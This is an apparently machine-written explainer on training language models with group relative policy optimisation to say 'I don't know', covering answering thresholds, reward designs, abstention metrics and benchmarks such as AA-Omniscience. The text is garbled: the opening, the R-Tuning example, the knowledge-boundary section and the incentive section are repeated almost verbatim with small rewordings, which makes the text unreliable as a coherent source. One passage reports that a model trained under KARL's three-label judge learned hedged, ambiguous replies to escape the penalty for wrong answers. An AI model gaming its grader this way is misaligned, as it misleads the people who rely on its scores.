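# Training language models to say "I don't know" with group relative policy optimisation

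## Why models guess, and how GRPO can change that

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. The model produces several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024 to improve a model's mathematics. Since 2025 researchers have also used it to train models to answer the questions they can and say "I don't know" to the rest. A response that withholds an answer in this way is called an abstention, a term that does not cover refusals to help with something harmful.

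In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked two fine-tuned models, "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" The correct answer is physics. The model with ordinary training on questions and answers output "Music", while the model trained to admit ignorance output "I do not know the answer." A factual question can therefore lead to a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. A reader may believe a wrong answer like "Music", but can look the answer up after an abstention. If the model could have produced "Physics", though, abstaining deprives the reader of a correct answer.

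### The knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. Researchers infer this boundary from the model's outputs because nobody can read it from the parameters, and the result depends on the method they use.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, count a question as inside the model's knowledge boundary if the model answers it correctly once under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. This test takes little compute and is repeatable, but they call it a heuristic indicator, not an absolute measure. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, sort their training questions without using correct answers. They use the probability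 of the least probable token in the model's answer as its confidence, treat high-confidence questions as known and low-confidence ones as unknown, and drop the ones in between.

A third approach, and the natural one for GRPO, is to sample the same question several times and count the correct answers. Getting six out of eight suggests that the model is right about three times in four. This estimate is more informative than a single pass or fail, but it is still rough, because a model that is right only half the time will get six or more out of eight about one time in seven.

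### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation of why a model outputs "Music" when it could abstain. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen such a fact once or never has little basis for an answer. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

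Later training does not remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, reading the dates day first as the prompt specified. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

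## Why models guess, and how GRPO can change that

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. The model produces several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 to improve a model's mathematics. Since 2025 researchers have also used it to train models to answer the questions they can and say "I don't know" to the rest. Withholding an answer in this way is called abstention, which does not include refusing to help with something harmful.

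*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compares two fine-tuned models' answers to the question "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" The correct answer is physics. The model with ordinary training on questions and answers output "Music", while the one trained to admit ignorance output "I do not know the answer." A factual question has three possible outcomes: a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Someone who reads "Music" may believe it, while someone who reads "I do not know" can look the answer up. But if the model could have produced "Physics", abstaining deprives the reader of a correct answer.

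### The knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. Nobody can read this boundary directly from the model's parameters, so researchers infer it from the model's outputs, and the result depends on their method.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, count a question as inside the model's knowledge boundary if the model answers it correctly once under greedy decoding, where it outputs the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. This test takes little compute and is repeatable, but they call it a heuristic indicator, not an absolute measure. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, sort their training questions without using correct answers. They measure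 the model's confidence by the probability of the least probable token in its answer, treat high-confidence questions as known and low-confidence ones as unknown, and drop the rest.

Another approach, and the natural one for GRPO, is to sample several answers to the same question and count how many are correct. Six correct answers out of eight suggest that the model is right about three times in four. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, but it is still a rough estimate, because a model that is right only half the time will get six or more out of eight about one time in seven.

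### The incentive to guess

A model may output "Music" even when it could abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen such a fact once or never has little basis for an answer. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

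Later training does not replace these errors with abstentions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. They attribute this failure to abstain to the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a blank scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, while a blank scores 0. Whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, some guess has a positive expected score, so abstaining is never the best choice.

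Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such benchmarks, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

The argument is about tests, but it applies directly to training. A binary reward uses the same grading scheme, separating correct responses from all others, and training makes whatever earned more reward more likely. The model does not need to reason about its score for this to happen.

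### When answering pays

The remedy is to make a wrong answer worth less than an abstention, and the size of the difference determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns $-L$. If the model's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering has an expected reward of

$$p - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L.$$

Abstaining earns $r$ for certain. So answering pays when $p(1+L) - L > r$, which rearranges to

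$$p > \frac{r+L}{1+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. With $r = 0$ and $L = 1$, it is 0.5. A question that the model gets right 60 per cent of the time is worth answering, since the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, against 0 for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining rises to $r = 0.5$ and $L$ stays at 1, the threshold becomes 1.5/2 = 0.75. The same question is no longer worth answering, because its expected reward of 0.2 is less than the 0.5 for abstaining. A binary reward has $r = L = 0$, so its threshold is 0.

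C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of labelling it. In the usual form of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $c$, and the system should answer only if its best label has a probability above $1-c$. The reward version is the same rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses $1-r$ and a wrong answer loses $1+L$, so $c = (1-r)/(1+L)$, and $1-c$ is the threshold above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where a system should answer above 0.8. The decision is the same at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96. To abstain well, a model therefore only needs to tell which side of the threshold a question falls on, not estimate its own accuracy exactly.

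Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the test itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes and 0 for "I don't know". Putting $r = 0$ and $L = t/(1-t)$ into the formula does give a threshold of exactly $t$. (They list a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, which looks like a slip: the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

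Chow's proof, however, assumes exact probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule is no longer optimal when the system has only estimates. It accepts inputs it should reject where an estimate is too high, and rejects inputs it should accept where an estimate is too low. Language models also have only estimates. The reward sets the confidence threshold below which a model should abstain, but the model can learn to apply that threshold only if something in its internal state distinguishes the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

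### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues (2024) developed GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the common algorithm for this kind of training, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same question.

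A training step begins with sampling. For each question, the current model generates a group of $G$ responses; Shao and colleagues used 64. Next a grader assigns each response a reward $R_i$. In their work the grader was a trained reward model, but for factual questions a comparison with the known answer will do. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

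$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for correct, abstained and wrong produce the same advantages as 1, 0.5 and 0. Both sets of rewards have an answering threshold of 0.5.

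The update itself works on tokens. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the sample. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a good response had a probability of 0.10, there is nothing more to gain from that term once the probability passes 0.12. For a token in a bad response the gain runs out at 0.08. Clipping matters when a trainer makes several updates from one batch of samples. Shao and colleagues made only one, and then $\rho$ is still 1 when the update happens.

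The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses, so a short response has the same total weight as a long one. If "I don't know" takes four tokens, a wrong answer takes 200, and both have the same advantage, each token of the abstention gets fifty times the weight of a token in the wrong answer. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which gives every token equal weight.

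Finally, the objective penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The estimate is zero where the two models give a token the same probability and grows as they diverge. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. Many later projects leave the penalty out, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum*, which does so to encourage exploration. Keeping the penalty does not reliably prevent a model from ending up refusing everything.

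Shao and colleagues used this recipe to raise their 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark.

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The question then has no effect on the model, apart from any KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups and trains only on questions with at least one correct and one incorrect sample.

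### A group of eight under a binary reward

Suppose the model gives eight responses to the DuBridge question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions. A binary reward gives 1 to each correct response and 0 to the other six, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
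| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Abstained | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes "Physics" more likely, which is good. It also makes "I don't know" less likely, with exactly the same advantage as "Music".

The link to the answering threshold is closer than it may look. Say that a share $a$ of the group abstains, and that the responses which do answer have an average reward of $m$. The group's mean is then $ar + (1-a)m$, and an abstention's reward minus that mean is

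$$(1-a)(r-m).$$

This is positive exactly when abstaining earned more than the average answer, which happens when the share of answers that were correct is below the answering threshold. In effect, GRPO applies Chow's rule to each question, estimating $p$ from the sampled answers. In the group of eight, $a$ is 1/4, $r$ is 0 and $m$ is 2/6, which gives −0.25, or −0.58 after division by 0.433.

Under a binary reward the threshold is 0, and the share of correct answers can't fall below that. If the model gets a question right even once in its eight attempts, abstentions have a negative advantage. If it never gets the question right, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, even though these are the questions on which it should learn to abstain. So a binary reward never directly makes an abstention more likely. Since the same parameters serve all questions, the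 model will probably come to abstain less on unknown questions too. A three-way reward, as in *TruthRL* (2025), addresses this problem by scoring a wrong answer below an abstention.

### Earlier methods

Before GRPO, researchers usually wrote abstentions into the training data. For R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues ran a model once over a set of questions and labelled each question certain if the model's answer was correct and uncertain otherwise. The main version keeps the correct answer in both cases and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant, the one that abstained on DuBridge, replaces the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of ignorance. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce the resulting text.

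On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the variant built on LLaMA-7B answered 44 per cent of the test questions from familiar domains and got 86 per cent of those right. The untuned model scored 72 per cent on the questions the variant answered and 38 per cent on the whole test, so the variant tended to answer questions the original model could already get right. This selection did not work for the smaller OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. That model's variant answered fewer than 6 per cent of the questions from familiar domains and got 22 per cent of those right, which is no better than chance.

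Researchers are still working on supervised relabelling. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that judging what a model knows from one answer per question produces bad labels, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. They train a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether it will answer correctly, then fine-tune the model only on the quarter of questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line. With Llama3-8B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, their combined score for answering and abstaining was 77.1, compared with 74.4 for R-Tuning.

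Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), samples several answers to each question and uses them to build preference pairs. If all the samples are correct, a correct answer ranks above a refusal. If only some are correct, a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, and if none are, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer. A reward model learns from these pairs, and PPO then trains the language model using that reward model. RLKF cut the share of all TriviaQA questions that Llama 2-Chat 7B got wrong from 38.8 per cent, measured without a system prompt, to 18.1 per cent. The share it got right also fell, from 58.9 to 50.1 per cent.

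Xu and colleagues also tried PPO with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for refusing and −1 for a wrong answer, so the three-way reward predates its use with GRPO. That model got 46.0 per cent of the arithmetic questions it chose to answer right, against 72.8 per cent with RLKF.

Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more relevant to later work. After fine-tuning on arithmetic alone, the model abstained on about 80 per cent of the GSM8K problems and got under 5 per cent of them right. With RLKF, which included GSM8K prompts without their answers, it abstained on about 43 per cent and got 17 per cent right. This isn't a clean test of reinforcement learning because the training data differed, but it shows that a learned habit of refusing can transfer badly to new problems.

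R-Tuning and RLKF both estimate the knowledge boundary before the main training begins, so their labels stay fixed while the model changes. GRPO draws new samples from the current model at every step, so the share of correct answers in a group reflects what the model can do at that point. *KARL* (2026) estimates the boundary directly from these training samples, with no separate relabelling. However, GRPO in its basic form can only reinforce abstentions that the model has sampled, so it has none to reinforce if the model never says "I don't know". Xu and colleagues, by contrast, could insert a refusal from a list of fifty when Llama 2 produced none for a question.

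## How accuracy and abstention are measured

Almost every measure of abstention starts from the shares of all questions that the model answers correctly ($T$), abstains on ($U$) and answers wrongly ($F$), where $T + U + F = 1$.

*KARL* gives these shares for three models, and the results show how much the choice of measure matters. All three are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each trained with GRPO and a different reward. Model A had a binary reward, B had a fixed three-way reward, and C had a reward that depends on whether any answer in the group is correct. The test questions come from NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

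| Measure (per cent) | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $T$ | 56.3 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Abstention rate | $U$ | 0 | 53.6 | 40.6 |
| Error rate | $F$ | 43.7 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Coverage | $1-U$ | 100 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Precision | $T/(1-U)$ | 56.3 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Selective risk | $F/(1-U)$ | 43.7 | 24.8 | 28.1 |

Coverage and selective risk are terms from research on classifiers that can reject an input. Selective risk is one minus precision, and it is easy to confuse with the error rate. Out of 100 questions, model B answers about 46 and gets about 12 of those wrong, so its error rate is about 12% of all questions and its selective risk is roughly 26% of the questions it answers.

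A has the highest accuracy and B the highest precision, but neither measure is enough to choose between them. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, a fault that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. Precision has the opposite fault, because a model can raise it by answering fewer questions. A model that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right has a precision of 100 per cent. Precision is undefined for a model that always abstains, because the formula divides zero by zero.

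### Scores with a fixed cost for errors

The simplest combined score is truthfulness, the main measure in *TruthRL*, which is the share correct minus the share wrong. Model A scores 56.3 − 43.7 = 12.6, B scores 34.9 − 11.5 = 23.4, and C comes first with 42.7 − 16.7 = 26.0. This score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and that an abstention does neither. (The word has another meaning in the work of Xu and colleagues, who use it for the share of responses that are either correct or abstained. On that measure B comes first, with 88.5.)

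TruthRL's general formula also gives abstentions a weight, which should depend on how people will use the model. With a weight of 0.5, B comes first with 23.4 + 26.8 = 50.2, followed by C with 46.3 and A with 12.6. With a weight of −0.5, A comes first with 12.6, followed by C with 5.7 and B with −3.4. Any of the three models can therefore come first on the same responses, depending on the weight.

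Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, set the cost of an error through the answering threshold $t$. A correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong answer loses $t$ and an abstention earns 0. At a threshold of 0.85, for instance, a correct answer earns only 0.15 while a wrong one loses 0.85. These are the rewards that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by $1-t$. The average over all questions is the cost-weighted utility:

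$$(1-t)T - tF = T - t(1-U).$$

Utility is accuracy minus $t$ times coverage, so it is positive only if the model's precision is above $t$. A model that always abstains scores 0 and so does better than any model with negative utility.

We can use this formula to find the thresholds at which each of the three models is the best choice. A and C have equal utility when $0.563 - t = 0.427 - 0.594t$, which gives $t = 0.136/0.406$, or about 0.33. C and B have equal utility at $t = 0.078/0.130 = 0.6$, and B's utility falls to zero at $t = 0.75$, which is its precision. So A is best below about 0.33, C is best from about 0.33 to 0.6, and B is best from 0.6 to 0.75. Above 0.75, it is better to abstain on everything.

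The same ranges may be easier to judge by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a correct one. A is the best model if the harm is less than about half the benefit, C if it is between half and one and a half times the benefit, and B if it is between one and a half and three times the benefit. Someone settling a pub argument might choose A, while a pharmacist might reasonably use none of the three.

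### Two formulas for reliability

Xu and colleagues wanted a single score that would penalise both guessing and excessive refusal. They began with a weighted average of $T + U$ and accuracy, where the weight $\alpha$ expresses how much users mind errors:

$$\alpha(T+U) + (1-\alpha)T = T + \alpha U.$$

With a fixed $\alpha$ this is another score with a fixed cost. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $\alpha$, a wrong answer earns nothing, and the answering threshold is $\alpha$. But Xu and colleagues then set $\alpha$ equal to the model's own coverage, $1-U$. Their reasoning was that a model that answers nearly everything should become more cautious, and one that refuses a lot should try harder to help. The result is their reliability score:

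$$(1-U)(T+U) + UT = T + U(1-U).$$

KARL uses this formula too. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, also credit Xu and colleagues for their reliability score, but their formula has precision where the original has $T+U$:

$$(1-U)\cdot\frac{T}{1-U} + UT = T(1+U).$$

KARL's version of the formula, unlike BAPO's, matches the original. The published results of Xu and colleagues confirm this. On arithmetic questions, their RLKF model had an accuracy of 31.9 per cent and a precision of 72.8 per cent, which means that it answered 43.8 per cent of the questions. The original formula gives 56.5, which matches their reported figure, while the BAPO formula gives 49.8.

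For models A, B and C, the original formula gives:

- A: 0.563 + 0 × 1 = 0.563
- B: 0.349 + 0.536 × 0.464 = 0.598
- C: 0.427 + 0.406 × 0.594 = 0.668

The BAPO formula gives:

- A: 0.563 × 1 = 0.563
- B: 0.349 × 1.536 = 0.536
- C: 0.427 × 1.406 = 0.600

C ranks first under both papers' reliability scores, but A and B swap places. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, even on the same questions.

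The original formula can also lower a model's score for replacing wrong answers with abstentions. For a given accuracy, $U(1-U)$ is largest when the model abstains on half the questions, so each such replacement beyond that point reduces the score. Model B already abstains on more than half. If it also abstained on every question it currently gets wrong, while keeping all its correct answers, it would make no errors, yet its reliability would fall from 59.8 to 57.6. Under the BAPO formula, the same change would raise its score from 53.6 to 57.6, which makes more sense. A model with no correct answers can get 25 points from the original formula by abstaining on half the questions, but it gets 0 from the BAPO formula.

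### What RA-F1 assumes about errors

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, combine precision and accuracy in a score they call RA-F1, for "Reliability-Aware F1". It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

$$\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{precision} + \text{accuracy}} = \frac{2T}{2-U} = \frac{T}{T + F + U/2}.$$

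The last form is the easiest to interpret. Accuracy divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions, and precision divides it by the number of questions answered. RA-F1 is in between because its denominator counts each abstention as half a question. Model A scores 1.126/2 = 0.563, B scores 0.698/1.464 = 0.477 and C scores 0.854/1.594 = 0.536. Model A scores highest, although it never abstains and gets 44 per cent of the questions wrong.

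If a model answers a small number of questions on which it previously abstained, with a probability $p$ of being correct, its score rises if $p$ is above some value. This value is the answering threshold implied by the score, and it reflects how heavily the score penalises errors. The last two columns of this table give the formula for the threshold and its value for model C.

| Score | A | B | C | Implied threshold | For C |
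|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.3 | 34.9 | 42.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability (Xu and colleagues, KARL) | 56.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 | $1-2U$ | 0.19 |
| RA-F1 | 56.3 | 47.7 | 53.6 | $T/(2-U)$ | 0.27 |
| Reliability (BAPO) | 56.3 | 53.6 | 60.0 | $T/(1+U)$ | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness | 12.6 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 56.3 | 75.2 | 71.9 | $T/(1-U)$ | 0.72 |

The threshold for RA-F1 is half the RA-F1 score, so it can never exceed 0.5. This makes the measure lenient towards guessing. At model C's threshold of 0.27, an error lowers the score by only a little over a third as much as a correct answer raises it. For precision, the threshold is the model's current precision, so a new answer raises precision only if it is more likely to be right than the model's average answer.

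Every score in the table except accuracy and truthfulness has a threshold that depends on the model's own behaviour. The threshold varies most for the original reliability score. It is 1 for model A, so A would gain by abstaining on any question it is not certain to get right. It is slightly below 0 for model B, so B would gain by answering even when its answer is sure to be wrong. Users' needs are unlikely to change in this way. Cost-weighted utility avoids the problem because the person running the test has to choose the threshold, and others can see that choice.

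### The question sets

The experiments with GRPO mostly use six sets of questions:

- NaturalQuestions (NQ) contains questions from Google users, most of which need a single fact.
- TriviaQA contains trivia questions that quiz enthusiasts wrote, and KARL treats it as the easier test of general knowledge.
- HotpotQA contains questions that combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- MuSiQue contains harder multi-step questions, made by linking single-step questions so that the answer to one is needed for the next.
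- 2WikiMultiHopQA contains multi-step questions built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of facts.
- CRAG, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, is for testing models that receive retrieved documents along with the question, though researchers also use it without them.

The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Before any abstention training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 71.6 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly in KARL's tests and 10.5 per cent of MuSiQue questions in TruthRL's tests without retrieved documents. On NaturalQuestions, KARL reports an accuracy of 38.7 per cent for the model before this training, and TruthRL reports 43.9 per cent. A gap of five points between papers may therefore come from the prompt or the test settings rather than the training method.

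Each question has one or more reference answers. A response that matches one shows that the model could produce the answer on that occasion, but the model may have been guessing. It is easy to guess correctly on the CRAG questions that ask which of two named things is larger. If the model had access to documents, it may also have taken the answer from them rather than from its parameters.

A mismatch is harder to interpret because, as Terven and colleagues point out, it does not by itself establish that the model hallucinated, or explain why. The model may lack the fact, or it may produce the right answer under a different prompt. It may also have learned a common misconception, in which case it will give the same wrong answer every time. Sometimes the response is correct but missing from the reference list.

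Reference answers don't show whether a model that abstained could have answered correctly, so they can't be used to distinguish a justified "I don't know" from an unnecessary one. Comparing models gives some evidence. Model A answered 56.3 per cent of the NaturalQuestions correctly, while model B, which started from the same parameters, attempted only 46.4 per cent. B must therefore have abstained on some questions that A got right, amounting to at least 9.9 per cent of all the questions. A direct test would be to make the abstaining model answer and sample it repeatedly. Nearly all the questions in these sets are answerable, whereas AbstentionBench includes many that are not.

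### Exact match and model judges

Exact match is the simplest way to grade a response. A program puts the response and the reference answers into a standard form, typically without capitals, punctuation or articles, and checks whether the response is identical to any of the references. If the only reference for the DuBridge question is "physics", the program marks "experimental physics" wrong. Terven and colleagues graded their main results this way, and a human review of a sample found correct answers that the program had rejected.

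For TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues used a looser rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer. If the reference answer is "physics", the rule accepts "He worked in physics", but it would also accept "chemistry, not physics" or a list of ten fields that includes physics.

Grading errors do more damage during training than during testing, because they change what the model learns. If the grading program marks only two thirds of a model's correct answers as correct, a model that is right with probability $p$ gets credit with probability $2p/3$. Under a reward that favours answering only when the chance of credit is above 0.5, $p$ must then be above 0.75, so the model learns to abstain on many questions it would usually get right.

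TruthRL compares two graders by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG twice with the same three-way reward, once with a rule-based grader and once with a language model as the grader. With the rule-based grader, the trained model had a truthfulness of −3.6 and an error rate of 3.6 per cent, which implies an accuracy of about zero and an abstention rate of 96.4 per cent. With the language model as grader, truthfulness was 37.2 and accuracy was 56.6 per cent. A plausible cause of the difference is that the rule-based grader rejected correct answers, though the experiment does not isolate this effect.

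A judge is a language model that grades another model's responses. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs a label. KARL uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the one it trains, and Liu and colleagues use GPT-4. A judge can recognise a correct answer that is paraphrased or spelled in a way the reference doesn't list, but it also makes mistakes.

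One way to check the grading is to repeat it with different judges, as TruthRL does for five methods on CRAG. Across three judges, the truthfulness score of its own model ranged from 35.6 to 39.7, while that of the next-best method ranged from 14.9 to 18.0. The choice of judge does not affect a difference that large, but it can change the order of methods with similar scores. Two of the judges put the untrained model slightly ahead of one with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the third reversed them. Repeating the grading also cannot detect errors that all the judges share, such as grading against an outdated reference answer.

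Hedged replies do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. KARL found that when a judge chose among all three labels during training, the model learned to give ambiguous replies. The judge could label such a reply correct if it happened to contain the right answer and an abstention if it did not, so the model avoided the penalty for being wrong. KARL therefore first searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know", counts any response containing one as an abstention, and sends only the rest to the judge.

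This stops a hedged reply from counting as correct, but it can still hide an error. One multiple-choice question asks what will probably happen after farmers get rid of the hawks that eat their chickens. The right answer is that there will be more mice and rats. A model trained with the fixed three-way reward replied that the number of chickens would probably increase, then added that it didn't know the exact outcome. KARL's grading counts this reply as an abstention, although the prediction is not the right answer. A correct answer followed by the same hedge would be counted the same way.

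### AA-Omniscience and the strongest models

Most GRPO experiments on abstention use small open models. For the strongest commercial models, the main source of comparable figures is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The instructions do not specify how confident it should be.

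A judge model then sorts the responses into four categories. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers in these categories, the main score is

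$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This metric is truthfulness with partially correct answers scored 0, the same as an abstention. It implies an answering threshold of 0.5, at least where partially correct answers are rare. A model can also avoid a penalty by giving a vague answer, such as a rounded number, if the judge accepts it as partially correct.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which differs from the error rate defined above. Its formula is $i/(p+i+a)$, so the denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In terms of the three shares, it is $F/(1-T)$. For models A, B and C it would be 100, 17.7 and 29.1 per cent, compared with error rates of 43.7, 11.5 and 16.7 per cent. The error rate equals the hallucination rate multiplied by one minus the accuracy.

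The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. It can rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 per cent of the questions right, gets 25 per cent wrong and abstains on the rest has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent. If it learns the answers to most of the questions it used to abstain on and reaches 70 per cent right, with the same 25 per cent wrong, its hallucination rate rises to 83 per cent.

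When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

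The first and third of these scores come from very different behaviour. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, at 68 per cent. Its main score of 46 implies that it gets about 22 per cent of all questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a main score of 54, which together imply an accuracy of about 59 per cent and an error rate of about 5 per cent. Carbon therefore gives around nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable, but also around 17 fewer wrong ones. By the same calculation as for models A and C, Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly half the credit for a correct one.

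Artificial Analysis now includes both sides of this trade-off in its general Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5 per cent.

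## TruthRL: a fixed reward for abstaining

TruthRL is GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer on every question. Zhepei Wei and colleagues, at Meta and the universities of Virginia and Washington, released *TruthRL* in September 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. They trained models on CRAG alone, using a language model to grade the answers, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

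### The group of eight under a three-way reward

The group of eight responses to the DuBridge question had two correct answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. With TruthRL's reward, the group's mean is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.829.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstained | 2 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.90 |

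The binary reward gave abstentions and wrong answers the same advantage, −0.58. Here abstentions have a positive advantage, so the update makes "I don't know" more likely, though a correct answer's advantage is five times as large.

If a group of $G$ responses has $n_c$ correct answers and $n_w$ wrong ones, its mean reward is $(n_c - n_w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so its reward minus the mean is

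$$\frac{n_w - n_c}{G}.$$

GRPO therefore reinforces abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, even if the group contains a correct answer. With three correct and three wrong answers, abstentions have an advantage of 0. With four correct and two wrong, their advantage is −0.30. This is equivalent to an answering threshold of 0.5, which Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also derive for this reward in *TIAR*.

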